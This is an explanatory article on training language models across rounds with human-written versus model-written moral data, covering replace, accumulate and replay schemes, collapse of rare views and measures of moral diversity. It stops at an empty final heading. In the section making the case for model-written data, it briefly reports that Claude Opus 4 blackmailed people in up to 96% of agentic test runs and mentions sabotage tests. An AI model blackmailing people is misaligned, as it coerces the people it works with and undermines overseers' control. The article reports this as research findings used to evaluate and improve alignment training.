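# Keeping Human-Written Moral Data or Replacing It with Model Outputs Across Training Rounds

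## What does it mean to keep or replace human moral data across training rounds?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are trained by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the models predict example text well. People used to write nearly all of those examples. Developers now also train new models on text written by earlier models, because it is cheap and easy to tailor. Some of that text is moral, including invented dilemmas, verdicts on them, advice to users tempted to cut corners, and rankings of answers. Training on this text gives each new model some of the earlier model's ethics, and the human writing used to train the first model can become a shrinking share of what later models learn from.

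Developers first train a model on *human moral data*, meaning moral text, verdicts on cases, reasons, and choices between two answers, all written or made by people. They then prompt the model to write new cases, judge them, or criticise and rewrite its own answers. Often they keep only the outputs that some judge prefers, a step known as *selection* or curation. The remaining outputs, called *model-written* or *synthetic* data, go into the training set of the next model, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle is a *round*, or generation.

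Parts of this loop are ordinary practice. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a new constitution describing the values it wants its models to have. The company reported that Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, responses and rankings of responses that can be used to train future Claude models. Anthropic had also asked earlier Claude models for input while drafting the constitution, so models had some influence even on the text that starts the loop.

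In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they built one such dataset. They split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem. Claude drafted the user's message, reviewed the draft, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without that final rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, compared with 1% when it was included. People supplied the principles, and a model wrote the dilemmas, the answers and the corrections. This was only one round, while the questions below concern what happens after many.

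### Where moral data enter a model

Moral data can enter training at four points. The first is *pretraining*, a long stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of general text. In *fine-tuning*, the model then trains on a much smaller set of example conversations. Developers often follow this with *preference comparisons*, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a *judge* (a person, a separate scoring model, or the model itself) scores outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

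*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that pretraining supplies the vast majority of the training data, but developers typically introduce the assistant's values only later. A developer could therefore keep every human moral essay in the pretraining text and still take all the fine-tuning examples, comparisons and scores from a model.

The evidence is mixed on whether the essays would still matter after later training. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models, found that fine-tuning on examples generally sets a model's values and that later preference training rarely realigns them. Kutasov and colleagues taught values through documents that resembled pretraining text, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which covers training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, cites one study in which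 such effects persisted and another in which they tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that human data used at one point in a training loop can have little influence at another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A small Gemma model wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma and judged them in pairs, and its preferences became the reward. Over training, its answers grew more prescriptive, with more "must" and "should" and fewer "because" and "even if". When the researchers repeated the training with synthetic dilemmas, 69% of the significant changes in style reappeared, at nearly full strength. The novels had barely shaped the style, which the researchers attributed to the model's role as judge. They ran each configuration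 only once and never tried a different judge, so that attribution is less secure than the finding about the novels. Still, anyone who reports that a training loop "keeps human data" should say where in the loop the data is used.

### Replace, accumulate, replay

Suppose people write one batch of moral data, and each model in turn writes a batch of the same size. There are three standard ways to assemble the next training set.

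- **Replace.** Each new model learns only from the latest model's outputs. Everything earlier goes, including the human batch.
- **Accumulate.** Each new model learns from the human batch plus every model-written batch so far.
- **Fixed-share replay.** Each new training set contains the same fraction of human data, whatever the amount of model-written data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, set replace against accumulate in controlled experiments, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) lists both beside a scheme that mixes the original data with the latest model's outputs alone. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the name "partially synthetic" for such a mixture, and fixed-share replay is the version in which the fraction never changes. With equal batches and a replay share of 20%, chosen only as an example, the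 human part of the training data is:

| Training set of | Replace | Accumulate | Fixed-share replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2nd model | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 5th model | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10th model | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 100th model | 0% | 1% | 20% |

Under accumulate, the share for model number *t* is 1/*t*. It shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture at round *t* as (1 − λ) times the human distribution plus λ times the current model's distribution, where λ is the synthetic share and may vary by round. Replace is the case where λ is 1, and the replay column above is the case where λ stays at 0.8. Accumulate does not quite fit the formula, because its model-written data comes from all the earlier models, and the outputs of the early ones may still be close to the human data.

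Under accumulate, the human share of the training set falls as model outputs are added, but the number of human items stays the same. Because the set keeps growing, each round of training takes more compute. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore studied a variant, accumulate-subsample, in which each model trains on a random sample of constant size. In this variant, the number of human items each model trains on also falls. If 100 of 1,000 human verdicts express a minority view, the tenth model will train on about ten of them.

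The same percentage of human data can also consist of different items. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) treats the selection of these items as a separate design decision, in which developers have to choose which original data to retain so that training stays tied to the goals people set. A 20% human share made up entirely of majority verdicts would preserve very little disagreement. Developers might also reuse the same human items each round or collect new ones, which matters if people's views change. "Real data" in this literature does not always mean human data. In the language experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the "real" text was TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated.

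### What else carries over between rounds

One training round can affect the next through the model's weights as well as through the training set. In *restarted* training, every round begins from the same initial model, so only the data carry over. In *continual* training, each round begins from the previous round's model, so the weights carry over too. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested both and found that the choice between them matters a good deal for whether a trait grows.

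The meaning of "replace" also depends on the model each round starts from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started every round with an untrained model, so once the original data was gone, that data could affect later models only through model outputs. Roe and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from pretrained models such as Qwen3. Such a loop can discard all its human moral examples and still start every round from weights shaped partly by human text.

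It also matters how a model turns what it has learned into a verdict. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a dataset of health worker photographs with twice as many nurses as doctors, where nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned labels two-thirds of new pictures "nurse", while one that always gives its top answer labels all of them "nurse", since that is the best single guess.

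Suppose the training data are verdicts on a moral case instead of photographs, and two-thirds of people call the case acceptable. A perfect sampler reproduces that split, so the next training set has the same proportions. A top-answer model writes "acceptable" every time. After nine batches from top-answer models, the tenth model's data are 100% "acceptable" under replace, about 97% under accumulate and about 93% under 20% replay. The tenth model still answers "acceptable" every time in all three cases, because that is the most common verdict even where the data include the dissenting human verdicts.

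Developers can control how a model samples its answers with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model gives answers at the rates it has learned, and lower values favour the common ones. Even at 1, the answers may not split the way people's do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used a temperature of 1 and found that, where people divided about evenly, many models gave nearly the same answer every time. This put them close to 50 percentage points from the human share, the largest gap possible in those cases.

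### Four things "tied to human sources" could mean

**The average verdict stays close.** The simplest test compares the share of people who call an act acceptable with the share of a model's answers that do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) prompted a model once for each human judgment of a dilemma and took the absolute difference between the two shares. For ratings on a graded scale, the test would compare means.

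**The spread of verdicts stays close.** If half of a group rate an act 1 out of 7 and half rate it 7, a model that always answers 4 matches their average but shows none of their disagreement. For a yes-or-no verdict on one case, the share of people answering yes determines both the average and the spread, so a model can match the average but miss the spread only on graded scales or in averages over many cases. The average and the spread can also go wrong for different reasons. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a loop that fits a bell curve to its own samples under replace. The curve's width shrinks to zero while its centre wanders away, and the wandering alone accounts for the unlimited growth in error.

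*KL divergence* is a common measure of the distance between whole distributions. To calculate it, we divide each answer's frequency among people by its frequency in the model, take the logarithm, and average over the answers people give. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal. Averaging over the model's answers instead gives a different number.

**Minority views survive.** A small overall distance can hide the loss of a view. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example in which people choose three answers at rates of 70%, 20% and 10%, while a model gives them at 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability has moved, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chooses. KL divergence reveals this loss only when it is averaged over the human answers, which makes it infinite. Averaged over the model's answers,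 it is only 0.12.

Wu and Bodhwani also recommend directly checking *coverage*, the fraction of human-supported views that the model produces. They pair it with *validity*, the fraction of the model's views that people actually support, because a model could otherwise score well on coverage by inventing positions. Checks by group are also necessary. In another of their examples, two equally large groups choose an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses these rates. The overall rate is still 50%, so the total matches even though the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

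**The reasons remain ones people give.** Two judges can agree that an act is wrong, one because it broke a promise and the other because it was disrespectful. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose from the same list of moral grounds. They calculated each ground's share of all mentions, then averaged the absolute differences between the human and model shares. They found systematic differences in grounds even where the verdicts mostly agreed. The measure covers only stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict.

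### Random error and directional drift

The central question is whether keeping human data holds a model's ethics near their human sources, in any of these four senses, or only slows their *narrowing*, the loss of spread in verdicts, values or reasons compared with people's. Decline over rounds is usually called *model collapse*, but Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of that term in 28 papers, so it is of little use until an author says whether it refers to changes in error, spread or rare cases.

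The answer may also depend on what kind of error each round adds. A finite batch of verdicts will by chance be slightly too lenient or too strict. When batches accumulate, these errors partly cancel, and each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that total error then stays below a fixed limit. *Drift*, by contrast, shifts verdicts in the same direction every round, as would happen with a judge that always prefers firm verdicts.

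As a toy example, suppose every model calls acts acceptable one percentage point more often than its training data warrants. Under replace, the excess over the original human data is ten points at the tenth model and a hundred at the hundredth. Under accumulate, the excess at the tenth model is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points, and this sum grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Under 20% replay, the excess is about 4.5 points at the tenth model and levels off at 5. Accumulate therefore does better than replay only through the 82nd model, and neither scheme returns the verdicts to the original human ones.

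Taori and Hashimoto proved a more general bound of the same form. In their loop, people add *m* newly labelled items each round and the model adds *k*. The total bias is at most (*m* + *k*)/*m* times the most that a single round of training can add. At a human share of 20%, that is five times. The proof assumes that new human labels always come from the same distribution as the first ones, and that each round adds little bias whatever the current data look like. A top-answer model breaks the second assumption whenever people disagree.

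## How do moral judgments written by models differ from those written by people?

Every training loop of this kind begins by replacing verdicts and reasons written by people with ones written by a model. Researchers can measure what this changes without training more models, by giving people and models the same cases and comparing their answers.

### From crowd workers to Claude

In 2020, moral data for language models came mostly from paid crowd workers and internet forums. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards an elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it.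 A model must predict which traits, such as "polite" or "rude", fit each version. ETHICS contains very little moral disagreement because the researchers wanted clear cases. They had other workers relabel the examples, threw out those with low agreement, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) left more room for conflicting judgments. Crowd workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, the advice column Dear Abby and a set of everyday stories, and wrote one to five rules of thumb about each. They produced 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For someone who punches a friend for stealing, the rules include both that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK. The collection covers only English-speaking cultures in North America, and its public release omits the details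 about workers needed to check results by group. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) therefore required a request to the collection's creators for the workers' age, gender and income.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) records how opinion split on each story. It contains 32,766 stories from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and commenters vote on who was in the wrong, along with 626,714 of those votes. In one story, the narrator shuts the door before a salesperson can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesperson. The median story has only eight votes, so the split on a typical story is a rough measure of opinion.

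Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, pooled earlier collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank of 1.7 million judgments and trained a model called Delphi to predict people's verdicts. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child OK, and killing one to please a child wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the data mix moral verdicts with medical advice and other judgments. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sound medical advice but not really a moral judgment. All these collections predate ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them, but it is harder to be sure of that with newer collections.

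In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 1.3 million of the queries that members of the public had typed into Delphi's online demo and filtered them down to 31,000 situations. They then had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties at stake in each, which produced ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 entries. The entries for telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, include honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in favour of it. GPT-4 wrote all the moral content, and people checked a tenth of the entries.

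In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had a model write the situations too. GPT-4o produced more than 2,500 dilemmas for testing other models, each with six possible actions that stood for different moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and sanctity. It then graded its own dilemmas against 20 questions. The researchers kept 1,079 dilemmas, and one researcher checked a tenth by hand.

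Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, also has models do the judging. A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and later compares pairs of answers and marks the less harmful one. Those marks replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still wrote the principles and judged which answers were more helpful. Anthropic has used the method on Claude since 2023, at first with a list of standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the length of the 2026 constitution at more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

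Datasets made with the constitution can be small. The set of user dilemmas described earlier, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice", has only 3 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on 14 million tokens of model-written stories about AIs that follow the constitution.

| Collection | Who supplied the situations | Who supplied the moral content | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (2020) | Crowd workers, some Reddit users | Mostly crowd workers | Over 130,000 examples |
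| Social Chemistry 101 (2020) | Reddit users and other writers | Crowd workers | 292,000 rules |
| Scruples (2020) | Reddit users | Reddit users | 626,714 votes |
| Norm Bank (2021) | Earlier collections | Crowd workers | 1.7 million judgments |
| ValuePrism (2023) | Users of the Delphi demo | GPT-4 | 218,000 entries |
| Moral foundations dilemmas (2025) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,079 dilemmas |
| Difficult advice (2026) | Claude | Claude, following the constitution | 3 million tokens |

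### Where models and people part ways

Russo and colleagues collected posts from the second half of 2024 from the Reddit forum that Scruples had used, along with each commenter's verdict and reasons. Because models train heavily on Reddit and might have memorized the threads, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell every post in neutral terms and discarded any retelling that the model still traced to the forum even once in three attempts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict and a short explanation each time.

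When at least nine in ten people agreed on a dilemma, the models came close to the human split. Across all dilemmas, GPT models, the best performers, missed the human share of "acceptable" verdicts by about 25 percentage points. A panel that drew its answers from all the models did slightly better, at 22 points. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap for GPT models grew to 34 points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict on a dilemma almost every time, usually "acceptable". Chance explains little of this gap, since a model that sampled at exactly the human rate would miss by only about 7 points on an evenly divided dilemma with 32 answers.

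These figures are for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the gap was larger for every model, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 25 to 34 points. Developers commonly use a low temperature when reliability matters, and one who generated moral verdicts this way would begin the first training round with a larger gap.

People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Russo and colleagues ran every explanation through Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues had trained on ValuePrism to recognise values in text. Kaleido found 3,783 distinct value expressions, which the researchers sorted into 60 values with help from GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while the people's top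 ten made up 35.2%. If all 60 values were equally common, any ten would make up about 17%. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of model mentions and 5.5% of human ones. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values models most underused compared with people.

The contrast is milder within a single dilemma. Normalised entropy, which is 0 when every explanation cites the same value and 1 when mentions are spread evenly across values, averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This suggests that much of the concentration comes from models citing the same few values across dilemmas, while people change their reasons to suit the case.

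The measured gap may be larger or smaller than the real one. Commenters read the original posts, but the models read retellings that may have lost the details that made a case contentious. The prompt also asked the models for a "concise explanation", while people wrote as much as they liked. Both differences could exaggerate the gap. But Kaleido learned what counts as a value from GPT-4's lists, so it may miss reasons that people give and GPT-4 rarely mentions, which would understate the gap. Reddit commenters also don't represent the general public, though that matters less when the question is whether models reproduce the people they learned from.

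### How much a better prompt recovers

Russo and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, they estimated how often people cited each of the 60 values. Before each verdict, they drew a few values at random according to those frequencies, gave each a weight, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. One draw might stress honesty and family, and the next might stress fairness and privacy, so repeated verdicts no longer rested on the same reasons.

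The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5, but that figure is somewhat suspect because chance alone should produce a larger gap with 32 answers. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, about two-thirds of the way to the human figure.

The models could produce a much wider range of moral reasoning than they did by default, but the right frequencies came from people. The researchers estimated these frequencies from human explanations in the same dataset they used for testing, so the method had an advantage it would not have on new cases. When they built the profiles from six broad moral foundations instead of the 60 detailed values, the results did not improve. A developer who had replaced all the human explanations with model-written ones could still use this method, but it would reproduce the models'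 own narrow frequencies.

### Narrowing that begins with human data

The gap can't all be attributed to model-written data. The models that Russo and colleagues tested had already gone through *post-training* (the training that follows pretraining), which can narrow the range of perspectives in a model's answers even when people supply every label. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated this effect in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They use the term *default collapse* for the concentration of a model's ordinary answers on one perspective.

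Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each at one end of a cultural value. One answer might put the group first, for example, and the other individual choice. (GPT-4 had written the questions, and research students had reviewed them.) The researchers took GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 and fine-tuned separate copies towards each end of six values, which made 12 runs per model. They then asked each copy questions it had not trained on, in three ways. One prompt gave no perspective, another told the model which side to take, and a third asked which answer expressed a given side. The results for Llama-3.1 were:

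| | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Can tell which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The shift in default answers is unsurprising, since the researchers trained for it. The second row is more worrying because it suggests that prompting may not recover lost views. After one-sided training, the model picked the favoured answer almost regardless of its instructions, even on topics it had never trained on.

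The model could still argue for the disfavoured side when the researchers removed the answer options and asked for free text, although less well. Its average score for following instructions to argue that side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. Brief training on recognition questions alone restored the ability to take either side in multiple choice. Some of that recovery may come from how closely the recognition prompts resemble the instructions to take a side. In free text, about 13% of the retrained models' answers were invalid.

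To test how much human disagreement would have prevented the collapse, Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by flipping the preferred answer on some of the training questions, then trained reward models on the results. With the strongest reward training, models gave the trained default on 92% of questions when the simulated population was unanimous, 93% when it was split 75 to 25, and 70% when it was split 55 to 45. These reward-trained models often put less than half their probability on the two answer letters, so the percentages are less reliable than those in the table, but the pattern fits the mathematics of the method.

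This kind of training balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the best balance, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power β*r*, where *r* is its reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores the majority's answer 0.1 higher. At β = 50, the odds in favour of that answer become *e*<sup>5</sup> to 1, or about 148 to 1. The size of the majority affects these odds only by changing the difference in reward, and a 75% majority was enough for the reward models to score its answer higher on nearly every question.

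The experiments isolate one value at a time, so they do not describe deployed models, which train on many goals at once. Still, they show that keeping human comparisons in a dataset does not preserve their minority views if the training method turns a majority into a near certainty. Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty that grows as the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a target the developer sets. It worked in two preliminary tests. A record of how people actually divide is the obvious source for that target.

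### The case for model-written moral data

The best argument for model-written data is that the human data have gaps. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data were chats with human feedback, and none of them showed Claude using software tools. In tests where it could use such tools, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. Crowd workers had not written examples for a situation that hardly existed yet, but a model could write thousands within days.

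Kutasov and colleagues found that the quality of model-written training data mattered more than the quantity. They first trained Claude on model-written scenarios much like the test, keeping only those in which the AI behaved well, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to 3%. A set of 3 million tokens of difficult advice matched the results of a set about 28 times larger that imitated the test. These results are evidence that a model can write useful moral reasons. But the tests involved blackmail and sabotage, which nearly everyone condemns, and Russo and colleagues found that models already match people where people agree, so we can infer little from these tests about what happens to a view that a third of people hold.

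Coverage is also the main claim for ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues found that GPT-4 listed a wider range of considerations than the average human annotator did. All three reviewers approved 91% of its entries, and when asked to add anything missing, they did so only 0.35% of the time. A separate check with 613 annotators from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the entries. These results are impressive, but accepting a value on a list is easier than thinking of one that is absent, and a paid annotator has little reason to try. The check may also have missed real differences between groups.

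ValuePrism found broad coverage of values and the moral gap study found a narrow set, probably because they asked models for different things. GPT-4 produced about seven values, rights and duties per situation when the prompt asked for everything relevant. Models that had to give a verdict and a brief justification relied on autonomy, care and well-being. So a developer could get broader data by asking for considerations instead of verdicts. That data still would not record how many people find each consideration decisive, which Scruples preserves and the prompting remedy needed.

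Human raters sometimes prefer a model's output to that of the model that wrote its training data. Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido entirely on GPT-4's entries, then had it generate 100 candidates per situation and filter out irrelevant and repetitive ones. Raters found the output of its three largest versions more accurate and more complete than GPT-4's. In the raters' judgment, then, one round of replacement with careful filtering improved coverage. The comparison did not include human-written lists.

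Model judgments are far cheaper than human ones. Russo and colleagues report a total cost of $556 for an experiment that involved roughly half a million verdicts with explanations, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Consistency would be useful when models judge the same case, but their preferences shifted when Jotautaitė and colleagues presented the same dilemmas in different formats. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that represented sanctity when it had several options, but it agreed to that action fairly often when asked about it alone. This weakens the argument that one model applying one constitution should judge more uniformly than thousands of strangers. The models' overall priorities were very similar, with care and fairness at the top and loyalty and sanctity at the bottom, whereas people's priorities differ. Similar priorities appeared in the dilemmas GPT-4o had written. Although the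 researchers selected for balance, care featured in 1,068 of them and sanctity in 803.

### How much narrowing does one replacement cause?

The difference depends on which human data the model replaces. ETHICS excluded contested cases by filtering for agreement, so model-written verdicts on similar cases would probably change little. Replacing the votes in Scruples would lose much more, because those votes are valuable for the disagreement they record.

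For data of that second kind, the results of Russo and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On an evenly divided dilemma, a gap of 34 points means that the less common verdict falls from 50% of the data to about 16%. Values outside the top ten fall from 65% of mentions to 18%. Mixing in human data reduces the loss in proportion to the human share, if we assume that human and model items mention equally many values and treat the two top tens as the same:

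| Second model's training data | Less common verdict on an evenly divided dilemma | Mentions of values outside the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 50% | 65% |
| Half human, as under accumulate | 33% | 42% |
| 20% human, as in the replay example | 23% | 28% |
| All model-written, as under replace | 16% | 18% |

None of these studies trained a second model on the outputs of the first, so these figures describe only the data such a model would learn from. If it favoured common answers, as the models in the moral gap study did, its answers would be even less varied than that data. Later rounds could widen the gap further, especially where a judge selects which outputs to keep.

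## Why does replacing the original data degrade a model, and why does keeping it help?

The estimates above cover a single replacement of people's verdicts with one model's. Further rounds add another problem, because each model learns from a limited batch of the previous model's outputs and cannot learn anything the batch happens to leave out. This would happen even if every model copied its training data perfectly.

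Researchers began warning about this in 2023, mostly in relation to web text and images rather than ethics. The best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), identifies three sources of error. First, a finite sample misses some things by chance and contains too much of others. Second, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. Third, the training procedure may favour some solutions over others, however much data there is. They consider the first source the main one, and it is enough on its own to ruin a model when model outputs replace the original data.

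### Why rare views disappear first

Suppose one of 1,000 verdicts on a moral case is unusual. A model that copies the frequencies exactly gives that verdict once per 1,000 answers on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that its next 1,000 answers won't include it. If that happens, the next model trained on those answers gives the verdict zero probability, and so does every later model. A verdict that appears ten times in the original 1,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of vanishing in one round.

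Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases *early* collapse. In *late* collapse, the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. With a fixed list of possible verdicts and perfect copying, replacing the data each round always ends with one verdict repeated forever. Each verdict's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A verdict that 10% of people give therefore has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming the only one.

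Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that an item's chance of surviving *k* training rounds depends mainly on the number of times it appeared in the original data, divided by *k*. By their formula, a verdict that appears ten times in a batch of 1,000 has at least an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds and at least about an 18% chance of surviving a hundred.

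Schaeffer and colleagues use the same mathematical setup to argue that total collapse is a remote danger. The expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to the batch size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For web text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

That reassurance is weaker for moral data, where the relevant count may be the number of verdicts on one case rather than all the text on the web. If a model learned each case separately, an evenly split case with eight votes (the median in Scruples) would become unanimous after roughly ten rounds. Real models also learn from similar cases, so the disagreement would probably last longer.

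### Why the spread shrinks

Graded ratings narrow in a similar way. Suppose we calculate the mean and variance of *n* ratings, replace the ratings with *n* new ones drawn from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. The variance tends to shrink even though this factor averages 1, because a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original. Over enough rounds, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*, so batches ten times larger preserve the spread for about ten times as long.

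In any one run, the centre eventually stops wandering because there is no spread left to sample from. But a few runs wander so far that the average squared error across all runs grows by the same amount every round.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse at predicting real text, although those models were also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

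This experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of it, the models' prediction error rose at first but then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text by *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling them. This favoured common text from the start, and may have caused some of the damage that would otherwise be attributed to small samples.

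### How old data limit the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out exactly what changes in linear regression when data accumulates across rounds. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. For example, it might predict a rating of how wrong an act is from how much harm the act causes and whether the people affected agreed to it. People rate a set of cases, with some random noise, and the first model estimates the weights from their ratings. It then rates the same cases, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from its ratings.

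Write *e*₁ for the error that noise in the human ratings causes in the first model's weights, *e*₂ for the error that noise in the first model's ratings adds, and so on. Under replace, each model inherits all the earlier errors and adds its own:

error of model *n* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + … + *e*ₙ

The errors are independent and average zero, so the expected square of their sum is the sum of their expected squares. After *n* rounds, the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved.

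Under accumulate, each model's estimate is the average of the estimates from all the batches so far. When model number *i* trains, the first *i* − 1 batches average out to the previous model's estimate. The new batch came from that model, so it gives the same estimate plus a new error *e*ᵢ. Since the new batch is only one of *i*, it moves the average by *e*ᵢ/*i*:

error of model *n* = *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3 + … + *e*ₙ/*n*

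Squaring these terms and adding them up gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) times the first model's squared error. The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many rounds there are.

Accumulate also uses more training data than replace, which could in principle explain the difference. The natural comparison is a loop that discards old data but has the latest model write *i* batches for model number *i*, so that the training set grows just as fast. The larger set reduces each round's squared error to 1/*i* of the first round's, and the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. This grows like the logarithm of *n*, slowly but without limit. The squared errors, as multiples of the first model's, are:

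| | Replace | Replace, with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd model | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10th model | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th model | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Upper limit | None | None | 1.645 |

Keeping old data therefore does more than enlarge the training set. The older batches come from people and from models that had picked up less error, so they keep the average near its starting point. A purely model-written set can do the same if it grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how fast the set must grow for estimates to stay near the truth. In the regression example, training the *i*-th model on *i*² batches from the latest model would give the same figures as accumulating data, but the tenth model would need 100 batches instead of 10.

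Starting with more human data also lowers the error at every round by the same proportion. The first model's squared error is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of features and *T* is the number of cases people rated. When there are far more cases than features, doubling the number of cases roughly halves the error at every round.

Kazdan and colleagues proved a similar result for the bell curve. If each round adds *n* samples and all earlier data is kept, the average variance levels off at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) of its original value. That is about 84% with 10 samples a round and 98% with 100. The centre still shifts somewhat from its original position, with an average squared error equal to the variance lost.

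The same formula applies to a yes-or-no verdict if we measure disagreement as the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts differ. Suppose ten people judge a case and each model generates ten sampled verdicts. On average, the tenth model retains 35% of the population's disagreement under replace and 85% under accumulate. Of the 15 percentage points lost under accumulate, 10 come from having asked only ten people.

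### Does this hold for real models?

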